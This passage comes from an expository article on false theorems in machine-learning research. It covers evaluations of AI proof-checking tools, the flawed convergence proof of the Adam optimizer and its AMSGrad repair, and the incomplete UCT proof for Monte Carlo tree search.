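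Labeling each value with its layer would distinguish these two graphs, but the theorem would still be false. For example, one graph could have a parent with two children, and another could have two copies of that parent with one child each, with the children's features the same in both graphs. Each child has exactly one parent, whose value is the same in both graphs, so the children's values match at every layer. $R$ therefore receives the same collection whatever functions the network uses, even though one graph has three nodes and the other has four. A correct theorem would have to cover fewer graphs, or the network would need information about which nodes share a parent.

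An ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control contains a more damaging mistake. The paper trains a model of a system on actions chosen uniformly at random. It then bounds the model's average error under any fixed sequence of actions by its average error under random actions, multiplied by the volume of the action space. The proof derives this bound by dividing the probability density of the chosen action by that of a random action. But a fixed sequence puts all its probability on a single action at each step, so it has no density and the ratio does not exist.

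A small example shows how the bound fails. Let the actions be the numbers from 0 to 1, which have volume 1, and suppose the model is exactly right for every action except 0.5. A random action has probability zero of being 0.5, so the average error under random actions is 0, but a controller that always chooses 0.5 encounters the error every time. According to the human reviewer, the mistake in the bound invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

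The checker underrated another false step. A NeurIPS 2023 paper assumed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. A matrix $M$ has this property if $x^\top M x$ is never negative for any vector $x$. Both of these matrices have it:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

But $x^\top AB\,x = -1$ for $x = (1, -2)$. The checker labeled the mistake minor, but the human reviewer considered it substantive.

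The checker also suggested a repair for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and the reviewers judged 157 of those repairs correct. The abstract reports correct repairs for 75.8% of the identified mistakes, but 157 is 75.8% of the suggested repairs and 65.4% of the mistakes.

One of the accepted repairs may be incomplete. An ICLR 2024 paper defines a "norm" for matrices by measuring the difference between each pair of columns with an ordinary norm and adding up the results. The proof had an equals sign where the triangle inequality needs $\leq$, and it omitted an absolute value. The checker corrected both slips, and the reviewer then considered the proof correct. But a norm must be zero only for the zero matrix, and this function is zero for every matrix whose columns are all the same. If the theorem is that the function is a norm, as the printed definition suggests, it also needs a restriction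 on the matrices. In Litvak's test, AI systems were worst at finding omissions like this one.

### Drafts checked before submission

Google built a checker for authors to use on their own drafts. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain why they didn't just run a model many times and pool the results. If each run raises 10 issues and has a 10% chance of including a critical error, an author would have to read about 100 issues from ten runs to find one critical error.

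The Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into segments by theme and gives more computing time to the harder ones. Separate agents examine each segment, with the whole paper available for context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches Google to catch invented references.

Google offered the tool to authors before the submission deadlines of two conferences, for STOC in November 2025 and for ICML in January 2026. Nearly every paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, depends on proofs, while papers at ICML, a large machine learning conference, contain much less theory on average. In a later survey, 11.6% of STOC respondents and 35.4% of ICML respondents said the tool had found significant gaps in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix.

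Some of these gaps were serious. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages of technical content. Another author's proof of a simple lemma was invalid, though the lemma was true. Jason Li of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that an error was easy to fix but took two hours to write down.

*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, states that the ICML figure applies only to authors whose papers contained theory. Neither the retrospective nor the paper gives the number of such authors. The total number of responses is 733 in the paper and 869 in the retrospective. The share of ICML respondents who found the feedback very or mostly helpful is 90.7% in the paper and 73.3% in the retrospective, and neither explains the difference.

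The tool checked about 4,500 papers for ICML, so there was one response for every five or six papers. Authors had more reason to respond if the tool had found an embarrassing error. The share of theory papers with a gap of this kind would be only 6% to 7% if each response covers a different paper, theory was equally common among the papers without a response, and none of those papers had such a gap. The true share is probably well above this minimum, but the survey can't show by how much.

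The response rate at STOC was probably much higher. The two trials together covered just over 4,700 papers, which leaves roughly 200 for STOC, and 124 people responded. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025), in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, report that authors had opted in more than 80% of submitted papers by the time the trial ended. But 11.6% of 124 respondents is only about 14 people.

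All of these figures are self-reported, and nobody independently checked the drafts. Only 55.8% of STOC respondents and 64.8% of ICML respondents found the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and one of the most common complaints was that the tool wrongly declared a proof incorrect. Authors who spent over an hour on a gap were presumably convinced it was real, so false alarms probably inflate the 11.6% and 35.4% less than these complaints suggest. Errors that the tool missed make those percentages too low, because the affected authors had nothing to report.

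Jayaram and colleagues think the gap between the conferences is probably due to lower standards of rigor at ICML, which is not a theory conference. This is plausible, but the trials differed in other ways. The STOC version of the tool looked only for mathematical errors, while the ICML version also examined experiments. Proofs at STOC may be harder for a language model to follow. That would explain why fewer respondents there found the feedback factual, and it could mean the tool missed more errors there. The ICML respondents were a smaller share of those who used the tool, so their answers may be less representative.

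Both percentages describe drafts. The trials were meant to have authors fix errors before anyone else saw them, so the published versions of these papers should have a lower error rate. The draft rate may be a better guide for papers whose authors used no such tool. Jayaram and colleagues write that reviewers rarely check STOC proofs in full, so errors like these would probably have gone unnoticed.

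### Errors that authors have acknowledged

Testing a checker on natural errors requires papers with known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of such papers drawn from withdrawal notices and PubPeer comments. It includes only errors that the papers' authors acknowledged and that a reader could identify from the paper itself. SPOT contains 91 errors in 83 papers from ten scientific fields, all dated 2024 or later. Of these errors, 59 led to errata and 32 to retractions. Only 37 concern equations or proofs, and most of the rest involve duplicated images or inconsistent data.

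Models did poorly on SPOT in 2025, though those results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten tested, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on SPOT's list. It did much better on equations and proofs, where it found 62.6% of the errors over four attempts combined.

The 6.1% also differs from precision in the usual sense, because SPOT counts every report that doesn't match its list as a false alarm, even if the report is correct. Son and colleagues thought models were very unlikely to find real errors outside the list, but *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, notes a documented case of a model doing so. If other fields resemble machine learning, where the corrected estimate is several mistakes per paper, a list with about one error per paper must be missing many smaller ones.

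Jayaram and colleagues tested their tool on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, the part of SPOT closest to machine learning theory. The tool found 26 (89.7%). A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model underlying the tool in this test, found 16 (55.2%). In one paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of linear maps, while the full tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

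Jayaram and colleagues list these results beside the 21.1% from 2025, but the figures aren't comparable. The 21.1% is o3's recall on all 91 errors, including duplicated images, which o3 was very bad at detecting. The grading also changed. Son and colleagues required a report to name the right error and location, whereas the new grader accepted any logically equivalent description of the error. A person then reviewed each of the new grader's decisions. Comparing 55.2% with 89.7% is fairer because both figures come from the same errors and the same grader.

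Even 89.7% can't be taken as the tool's recall on natural errors in general. With only 29 errors, the true rate could be between about 73% and 98% by chance alone. More importantly, SPOT contains only errors that somebody had already noticed, and unnoticed errors are probably harder to find. The papers date from 2024 and their withdrawal notices are public, so a 2026 model may have seen some of them in training.

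Other tests show that language models still miss hard errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark of mathematics preprints with errors that their authors later corrected. The benchmark was still very challenging for models in May 2026. Even several reviews that find no errors are weak evidence that a proof is correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify caught an error that broke a repaired proof after three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex had found nothing.

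### Searching for false theorems

None of these figures is the share of theorems that are false. An October 2026 study for MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, measured something much closer. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, who co-wrote the study, summarizes the results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from mathematics preprints and looked for an explicit counterexample to each. After a verification step, the study sorted the papers by how serious the model's findings were.

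| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Theorem fails as written, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

In the older group, 64% of papers had a main theorem that failed in some way as written, but only 6% had one that needed reworking. Many of the mildest failures are presumably like those Browning and colleagues found in the *Annals*, where a theorem was false only in a trivial case. Checking a proposed counterexample is usually much easier than judging whether a proof has a gap, so false alarms should be less of a problem than in a general search for mistakes. If the counterexamples are correct, the 6% is a minimum, because the model may have missed some false theorems. Searching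 for counterexamples also can't detect a bad proof of a true theorem.

The newer group contains only two papers with a major error. If the rate were still 6%, a sample of 137 would include two or fewer about 1% of the time, so the drop is probably real. Gehrunger mainly attributes it to authors running their drafts through a model and fixing what it finds before posting. But more of the recent papers may also be partly written by AI, and models may have more trouble finding errors in AI-written arguments. In that case the true error rate may have fallen less than the reported one.

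The MathArena sample consists of mathematics papers, and the audit by Bianchi and colleagues gives no matching figure for machine learning because it does not count theorems separately from other formulas. A search for counterexamples would also miss theorems that are true but useless. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of an ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper arguing that training on a small synthetic summary of a data set protects the privacy of the people in it. Critics found that its theory assumed something stronger than its conclusion, which made the theoretical results meaningless.

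A newer study covers optimization, the branch of mathematics behind most training algorithms. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) describes AI audits of 50 papers from two journals. The audits produced 1,105 candidate findings. In one finding, the conclusion of a published theorem becomes $0 \geq 2$ on an example with three variables. As of August 2026, experts had not yet reviewed the findings, and Udell warns that the audits do not establish how common errors are.

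## The convergence proof of the Adam optimizer

Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced Adam, the most popular algorithm for training neural networks, with a proof that it converges, but the theorem is false. They presented the paper, *Adam*, at ICLR in 2015. OpenAI used Adam to train GPT-3, and Meta and DeepSeek used a close variant, AdamW, to train Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

Training changes a network's parameters in many small steps. Each step uses a gradient $g_t$, the slope of the loss, which measures the network's error on the current batch of data. For each parameter $x$, Adam keeps a moving average of the gradient and another of its square:

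$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

It then moves the parameter by

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha_t \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}.$$

The average $m_t$ gives the step momentum, and dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ lets parameters with small gradients keep moving. The numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old gradients fade, and Kingma and Ba recommend 0.9 and 0.999. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects this bias by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which is called bias correction. In practice, Adam also adds a tiny constant to the denominator.

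The theorem concerns a game in which the algorithm picks a point $x_t$ before it sees the loss function $f_t$. Its regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single point in hindsight:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x).$$

Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret $R(T)/T$ shrinks to zero. They assumed that the losses are convex, that the gradients and the distances between points are bounded, that $\beta_1^2 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, and that the step size is $\alpha_t = \alpha/\sqrt{t}$ while the momentum decays over time. The bound was supposed to hold for every sequence of losses under these conditions.

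### An upper bound that can be too low

In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) located the main error. Their paper first appeared at ICLR in 2018 and won a best paper award there.

The error is easiest to see with one parameter and no momentum. Let $s_t = \sqrt{v_t}/\alpha_t$, the inverse of Adam's effective step size, and let $d_t$ be the distance from $x_t$ to the best point. The proof bounds the regret by a smaller remainder plus

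$$\frac{1}{2}\left[s_1 d_1^2 + \sum_{t=2}^{T} (s_t - s_{t-1})\,d_t^2\right].$$

No distance $d_t$ exceeds some limit $D$, so the proof replaces every $d_t^2$ with $D^2$. The sum of differences then telescopes to $\frac{1}{2}D^2 s_T$, which grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

Replacing $d_t^2$ with a larger value gives an upper bound only if $s_t$ never decreases. When $s_t$ decreases, $s_t - s_{t-1}$ is negative, so a larger multiplier makes the term smaller. For example, if the difference is −5 and $d_t^2$ is 3, replacing 3 with 4 changes the term from −15 to −20.

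For plain gradient descent, $s_t$ never decreases, because $\alpha_t$ shrinks and there is no $v_t$. It also never decreases for AdaGrad, an older method that gives all past squared gradients equal weight. But Adam gives older squared gradients less and less weight, so $v_t$ can drop quickly after a large gradient.

Reddi and colleagues also report problems in two supporting lemmas. One of them states that

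$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{|g_t|}{\sqrt{t}} \leq 2G\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t^2}$$

whenever no gradient exceeds $G$ in size. With $G = 0.1$ and a single gradient of 0.1, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.02. Requiring a larger $G$ doesn't help, since for $G = 1$ and the gradients $1, 1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{3}, \dots$ the inequality fails from the 31st step on. A correct version replaces $2G$ with $\sqrt{1+\log T}$.

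### A problem on which Adam goes the wrong way

A proof with errors can still have a true conclusion, so Reddi and colleagues also constructed a counterexample. The point $x$ must stay between −1 and 1, and any step that would leave this interval stops at its end. The loss is $Cx$, with $C > 2$, on every third step starting with the first, and $-x$ on the other steps. The losses over three steps add up to $(C-2)x$, which is smallest at $x = -1$.

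When $C = 3$, there is no momentum ($\beta_1 = 0$) and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2) = 0.1$, the value of $v_t$ settles into a repeating pattern after a few cycles. It equals 8.21 after the gradient of 3, because $0.1 \times 1.07 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.21$, and the next two values are calculated the same way.

| Gradient | $v_t$ | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | $3\alpha/\sqrt{8.21} = 1.05\alpha$ toward −1 |
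| −1 | 1.72 | $\alpha/\sqrt{1.72} = 0.76\alpha$ toward +1 |
| −1 | 1.07 | $\alpha/\sqrt{1.07} = 0.97\alpha$ toward +1 |

One cycle moves $x$ by about $1.05\alpha$ toward −1 and $1.73\alpha$ toward +1, a net drift of $0.68\alpha$ toward +1, the worst point. Because $\beta_2$ is so small, $v_t$ is close to the square of the current gradient, so dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ reduces the gradient of 3 to about 1. The three steps are therefore similar in length, and two of them move $x$ toward +1.

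This arithmetic ignores bias correction and treats the step size as constant. These simplifications matter most in the first cycle, where the step sizes are $\alpha$, $\alpha/\sqrt{2}$ and $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$. With bias correction and these step sizes, that cycle moves $x$ by $1.00\alpha$ toward −1 and $1.10\alpha$ toward +1, so $x$ still drifts in the wrong direction. In later cycles the step sizes are more nearly equal, and the bias correction soon becomes negligible. The shrinking steps don't stop the drift before $x$ reaches +1, because the sum of $1/\sqrt{t}$ is infinite.

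Near +1, the losses in a cycle add up to about 1, compared with −1 at the best point. The regret therefore grows by about 2 every three steps, and the average regret approaches 2/3 instead of 0.

The failed step of the proof accounts for this regret. Between steps 100 and 101, $s_t$ falls from about $28.6/\alpha$ to $13.2/\alpha$. Once $x$ is near +1, replacing $d_t^2$ with $D^2$ makes the supposed upper bound too low by about 3.4 per cycle. Adam's moves are proportional to $\alpha_t$ and the drops in $s_t$ are proportional to $1/\alpha_t$, so this shortfall does not shrink with the step size. The total shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, faster than a bound that grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

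Kingma and Ba's version of Adam does not confine its points to an interval, and their theorem assumes that the points stay within a fixed distance of each other. The counterexample also meets this assumption if every loss has slope 3 beyond +1. Adam then stays near +1 without any cutoff, and its average regret relative to the point −1 still approaches 2/3.

Adam can fail with the recommended $\beta_2 = 0.999$ as well as with $\beta_2 = 0.1$. Reddi and colleagues proved that for every fixed pair with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, a condition the recommended pair satisfies, Adam fails on some problem. Their construction uses a large slope $C$ once every $C$ steps. In one experiment with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the slope was 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again ended up at the worst point. Putting the losses in random order did not prevent the failure.

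### More than three years as an accepted theorem

The false theorem stood for more than three years, and other researchers used it in their own work. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) restates it as "Theorem 1 (Adam has no-regret)". In a January 2017 revision of their paper, Kingma and Ba thanked a reader for spotting an error in the derivation of AdaMax, a variant of Adam, but the revision still contains the false theorem.

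Two master's students in Germany, Sebastian Bock and Josef Goppold, independently noticed mistakes in the proof. In *An improvement of the convergence proof of the ADAM-Optimizer*, Bock, Goppold and Weiß (2018) repaired parts of it and stated a conjecture that they said would complete it. No true conjecture could complete the proof, because the theorem is false.

Adam's practical success helps explain why the error lasted. Kingma and Ba wrote that their experiments "confirm the analysis on the rate of convergence in convex problems." They had trained a simple convex classifier on images of handwritten digits, using the step sizes from the theorem, and Adam did well. But the theorem covers every possible sequence of losses, and good results on a few ordinary data sets can't rule out a sequence on which Adam fails.

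The recommended settings also make failures harder to find. If $\beta_2$ is the recommended 0.999 instead of 0.1 in the three-step problem, $v_t$ stays near 3.67. Each cycle then moves $x$ by $1.57\alpha$ toward −1 and only $1.04\alpha$ toward +1, so Adam finds the best point.

Most users had little reason to examine the theorem, because they adopted Adam for how well it worked in practice. Kingma and Ba also acknowledged that their analysis did not apply to nonconvex losses, which neural networks have. Reddi and colleagues mention cases where algorithms like Adam had failed to converge, typically when a few batches gave large and informative gradients, but a failed training run can have many causes and does not show that a particular line of a proof is wrong.

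*Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, still states that Adam has $O(\sqrt{T})$ regret, despite the correction. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) reports that Kingma and Ba's paper had nearly 250,000 citations by July 2026.

### The repair and its own faulty proof

Reddi and colleagues proposed a modified algorithm, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest $v_t$ so far, so $s_t$ cannot decrease. In the three-step example the largest $v_t$ is 8.21, so a cycle moves $x$ by $1.05\alpha$ toward −1 and only $0.70\alpha$ toward +1. They also proposed raising $\beta_2$ over time. If $\beta_2$ equals $1 - 1/t$ at step $t$, $v_t$ is the average of all past squared gradients, as in AdaGrad.

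Their proof for AMSGrad followed the outline of Kingma and Ba's and inherited another mistake from it. Phuong and Phong (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found it in a sum of terms of the form

$$\frac{s_t}{2(1-\beta_{1,t})}\left(d_t^2 - d_{t+1}^2\right).$$

Here $\beta_{1,t}$ is the momentum setting at step $t$, which may vary but never exceeds $\beta_1$. The term $s_t$ now uses the largest $v_t$ so far. The proof replaces $\beta_{1,t}$ with $\beta_1$, which makes the fraction larger. But when a step moves $x$ farther from the best point, $d_t^2 - d_{t+1}^2$ is negative, so the replacement makes the whole term smaller. Reddi and colleagues had already fixed one instance of this error, multiplying a negative number by an upper bound, but they missed this one.

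Phuong and Phong ran AMSGrad on the problem with slopes of 1010 and −10 and showed that this happens in practice. The difference $d_t^2 - d_{t+1}^2$ was about 0.0126 at the first step (misprinted in the paper as 0.00126) and −0.0009 at the second. They found the same oversight in three papers besides Kingma and Ba's, including the attempted repair by Bock and colleagues.

This time the theorem held with a minor change. Phuong and Phong posted their paper on 7 April 2019, and Reddi and colleagues posted a corrected proof 12 days later. The correction multiplies one term of the bound by a missing factor of $2/(1-\beta_1)$, which is 20 when $\beta_1 = 0.9$, but the average regret still goes to zero. Later work proved a $\sqrt{T}$ bound for AMSGrad even with constant momentum, but Heilman and Mohanty write that Adam still appears to be more widely used.

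### Choosing the parameters before or after the problem

Adam's good record and the counterexamples are compatible. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, pointed out that Reddi and colleagues fix $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ first and then choose a problem to defeat them. Someone training a network has the problem first and can adjust the parameters to it. The two results put their quantifiers in opposite orders:

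- for every pair $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, there is a problem on which Adam fails (Reddi and colleagues);
- for every problem of a certain kind, there are pairs $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ with which Adam converges (Zhang and colleagues).

Both can be true, because each problem can have a pair of β1 and β2 values that works even if no single pair works for every problem. Kingma and Ba's theorem needed one pair that works for all of them.

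Reddi and colleagues had anticipated this solution but objected that in a large model it would typically require choosing separate values for each parameter of the network, which would defeat the purpose of an adaptive algorithm. Zhang and colleagues showed that one pair $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ for the whole network is enough. For a fixed number $n$ of batches and smooth losses whose gradients don't vary too much between batches, Adam converges if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1 and $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$.

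"Converges" is a weaker claim here than in Kingma and Ba's theorem. The result covers nonconvex losses, but it guarantees only that the expected gradient is small at some step, which can happen far from the best point. In general the gradient doesn't shrink all the way to zero. It does if every batch has zero gradient wherever the total gradient is zero, which is a reasonable assumption for a network large enough to fit all its training data.

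The theorem also gives little information about the default settings. The extended version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), requires $1 - \beta_2$ to be at most a constant times $(1-\beta_1^n)/n^5$, where $n$ is the number of batches, when the algorithm draws batches at random with replacement. With 1,000 batches, that is about $10^{-15}$ times the constant, whereas the default value of $1-\beta_2$ is $10^{-3}$. The paper does not claim that the threshold is tight, and Adam evidently works at values far above it.

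The qualitative advice has better support. Splitting the data into more batches makes each batch smaller, so under the theory, $\beta_2$ should be higher when batches are small. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite on a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, the best $\beta_2$ was 0.999 for batches of 64 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more. In their own test of 2,500 pairs of Adam's parameters on two image data sets, the error was about 1.4 times as large when both parameters were small.

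Heilman and Mohanty later showed that for every fixed pair of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ there is a problem with slopes no larger than 3 on which Adam's average regret does not vanish. The earlier counterexamples left out pairs with $\beta_1 \geq \sqrt{\beta_2}$ and could need very large slopes when the parameters were near 1. The new ones use the same three-step cycle with $C$ slightly above 2. No extra condition on $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ alone can therefore make Kingma and Ba's original theorem true. This puts it among the theorems that are false and cannot be repaired unless the algorithm changes or the parameters may depend on the problem or vary over time.

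Adam's failure on this cycle can be too small to notice. By Heilman and Mohanty's formulas, Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and no momentum drifts toward +1 only if $C$ exceeds 2 by less than about 0.00075. Its average regret is then less than 0.0005 per step, even though every slope has magnitude at least 1.

Other recent results also depend on the setting. *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2022) proves that Adam converges on smooth losses with bounded gradients with the right parameters, but not with the defaults. *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) extends convergence guarantees to losses with corners, and in one of its results $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal and approach 1 as the planned run gets longer. According to Heilman and Mohanty, *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) proves that on a class of simple bowl-shaped problems with random data, Adam converges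 to the true minimum if and only if the data distribution is symmetric. The three-step counterexample is asymmetric, with one large gradient balanced against two small ones.

Proofs in this literature still contain errors. The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues also includes a theorem that Adam can diverge to infinity when $\beta_2$ is small. Its example joins straight lines to parabolas at $x = -1$, with slopes that depend on a number $a$. Heilman and Mohanty noticed that the pieces meet only when $a = 1$. For other values the functions have jumps, but the theorem requires smooth functions. The 2022 version used $a = 1$, so the jumps appeared when Zhang and colleagues generalized the example. Heilman and Mohanty also think the proof covers fewer parameter pairs than the theorem claims. They think the jumps can be fixed and suggest a different example that should give the intended result.

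## Two reinforcement-learning theorems: tree search and off-policy gradients

Like Adam, two influential algorithms in reinforcement learning came with faulty proofs but worked well in practice. Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from rewards. At each step, an agent observes a state, such as a position in a game, and takes an action, which brings a reward and a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on.

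### A bandit rule at every node

A program can choose a move by simulating many continuations and comparing the average results. Monte Carlo tree search stores these results in a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT, a popular rule for deciding which branch to simulate next.

UCT treats every node as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payoffs. The gambler has to try them all but wants to spend most plays on the best one. A rule called UCB1 picks the machine with the highest value of

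$$\bar{X}_s + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{s}},$$

where $\bar{X}_s$ is the machine's average payoff over its $s$ plays so far and $t$ counts the plays of all machines. The second term is an exploration bonus. After 100 plays in total, it is 0.96 for a machine with 10 plays and 0.34 for one with 80.

The logarithm comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and are independent with the same mean, the average of $s$ of them falls short of that mean by $c$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2sc^2}$. Setting $c$ equal to the UCB1 bonus, $\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$, makes this bound $e^{-4\ln t} = t^{-4}$. The best machine's average therefore rarely falls below its true mean by more than the bonus, and UCB1's expected regret grows only like $\log t$.

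### Payoffs that depend on choices below

At an inner node of the tree, an action's payoff is the result of the rest of the simulation, which depends on the actions chosen at the nodes below. UCB1 chooses those actions too, and it tries bad ones often at first and seldom later, so the expected payoff changes over time. The payoffs are also not independent, because an unlucky early result changes which actions UCB1 tries next at the lower node. Hoeffding's inequality requires independence, so it no longer gives the $t^{-4}$ bound.

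Kocsis and Szepesvári knew about the drift. They assumed that the average payoffs converge in expectation and that the $t^{-4}$ bound still holds with the bonus scaled by a suitable constant. They then argued by induction from the bottom of the tree, where payoffs are independent, that these conditions hold at every level. Their paper omits most of the proofs for lack of space, but a longer report from the same year includes them.

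Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the induction fails. The longer report uses a lemma to show that payoffs at the next level also concentrate tightly around their mean, but the lemma requires a certain sequence to be conditionally independent, and that sequence isn't. Shah, Xie and Xu call the proof of the main theorem "incorrect as stated" and cite Szepesvári himself for the verdict that it is incomplete.

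They also doubt that anyone can prove the missing step. Audibert and others had already shown that even with ordinary slot machines, the probability of a large regret under UCB1 can shrink like a power of the number of plays instead of exponentially. The journal version, *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022), adds that this happens when the best machine sometimes pays less than the second-best machine's average.

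### A larger bonus

Shah and colleagues repaired the induction by changing the algorithm. Their bonus is proportional to $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$, which grows much faster with $t$ than the logarithmic one, so the search explores more. They also assume less about the payoffs. For an action with long-run mean $\mu$, they require only that

$$P\left(|n\bar{X}_n - n\mu| \geq z\sqrt{n}\right) \leq \frac{\beta}{z^{\xi}}$$

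for all $n$ and all $z \geq 1$, with constants $\beta$ and $\xi$. They proved that if the payoffs of every action at a node satisfy this bound, the node's own payoffs satisfy it with $\xi/4 - 1$ in place of $\xi$ and a larger $\beta$. An exponent of 1 three levels up therefore takes an exponent of 148 at the bottom. That is available, because independent bounded payoffs satisfy the bound for any $\xi$.

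After $n$ simulations, the error in the estimated value of a state is then at most a fraction of the error in the values assigned to the leaves, plus a term of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. This rate is slower than the one Kocsis and Szepesvári claimed. Shah and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had already used a polynomial bonus, $t^{1/2}/s$. Their result covers problems in which an action always leads to the same next state, and *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) extends it to random transitions.

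### Which part of the original claim is false

Shah and colleagues refute the proof but give no example in which UCT itself breaks the theorem. The theorem concerns problems that end after a fixed number of steps, and it makes three claims:

- UCT's probability of picking a wrong first action goes to zero;
- it does so at least as fast as some power of $1/n$;
- the expected average payoff comes within order $\log n / n$ of the best possible.

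The first claim is true if the problem has finitely many states and actions. An action's bonus grows without limit while the action goes unchosen, so UCT tries every action infinitely often. At the bottom of the tree, the averages therefore converge by the law of large numbers. Once the averages at one level are close to their limits, UCT picks an inferior action at a node one level up only about $\log n$ times in $n$ visits to that node. The node's average therefore converges to the value of its best action, and the same reasoning applies at each higher level. This argument does not give a rate of convergence.

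The claimed rates are false when payoffs are random. In a two-step counterexample, the player can stop and receive 0.55, or continue and choose between a safe 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Continuing and gambling is best, with an average payoff of 0.6. The theorem uses twice the UCB1 bonus for a two-step problem.

Suppose the gamble pays nothing on its first $32 \ln s$ tries. From then until the $s$-th visit to the second step, the gamble's bonus is at most $2\sqrt{2\ln s/(32 \ln s)} = 0.5$, so UCT chooses the safe option and the average payoff at that step stays at or below 0.5. The probability of such a losing streak is $0.4^{32\ln s}$, or about $s^{-29}$. This shrinks only polynomially in $s$, but the induction requires it to shrink exponentially.

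The same thing happens at the first step, where the bonus for continuing falls to 0.05 after $3{,}200 \ln n$ visits. If the average after continuing is still at most 0.5, UCT stops at 0.55 in every remaining simulation up to the $n$th. With $s = 3{,}200 \ln n$, the probability of a wrong choice after $n$ simulations is at least of order $(3{,}200 \ln n)^{-29.3}$, which falls more slowly than any power of $1/n$. The expected shortfall in payoff is about 0.05 times this probability, so it also falls more slowly than $\log n / n$.

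Nobody will observe this, because the shortfall exceeds $\log n/n$ only after more than $10^{180}$ simulations. With a bonus of $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$, the losing streak would have to last about $4\sqrt{s}$ tries, which is far less likely for large $s$.

Without randomness, the $\log n/n$ rate is correct. In *Agent-UCT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a regret bound of $A\log(T+1) + B$ over $T$ simulations on any finite tree with fixed payoffs, and they checked the chain of lemmas in Lean. Their algorithm penalizes branches that take more resources to evaluate, but setting the penalty to zero gives plain UCT with a logarithmic bonus. The proof needs no concentration inequality because the bound holds for every history of the search.

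However, the constants $A$ and $B$ can be enormous. In a standard example, the player moves along a chain of $D$ steps with the largest reward at the far end. The player can leave early for a smaller reward, which shrinks the longer the player waits. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, prove that UCT's regret in this example can reach a tower of exponentials whose height grows in proportion to $D$. Coquelin and Munos published the result in 2007, but their proof contained an oversight for rewards between 0 and 1, which the new proof fixes.

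The 2006 argument is still in use. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) relies on it, including its assumption that payoffs concentrate, in the convergence proof for a network-defense planner.

### The term missing from the off-policy gradient

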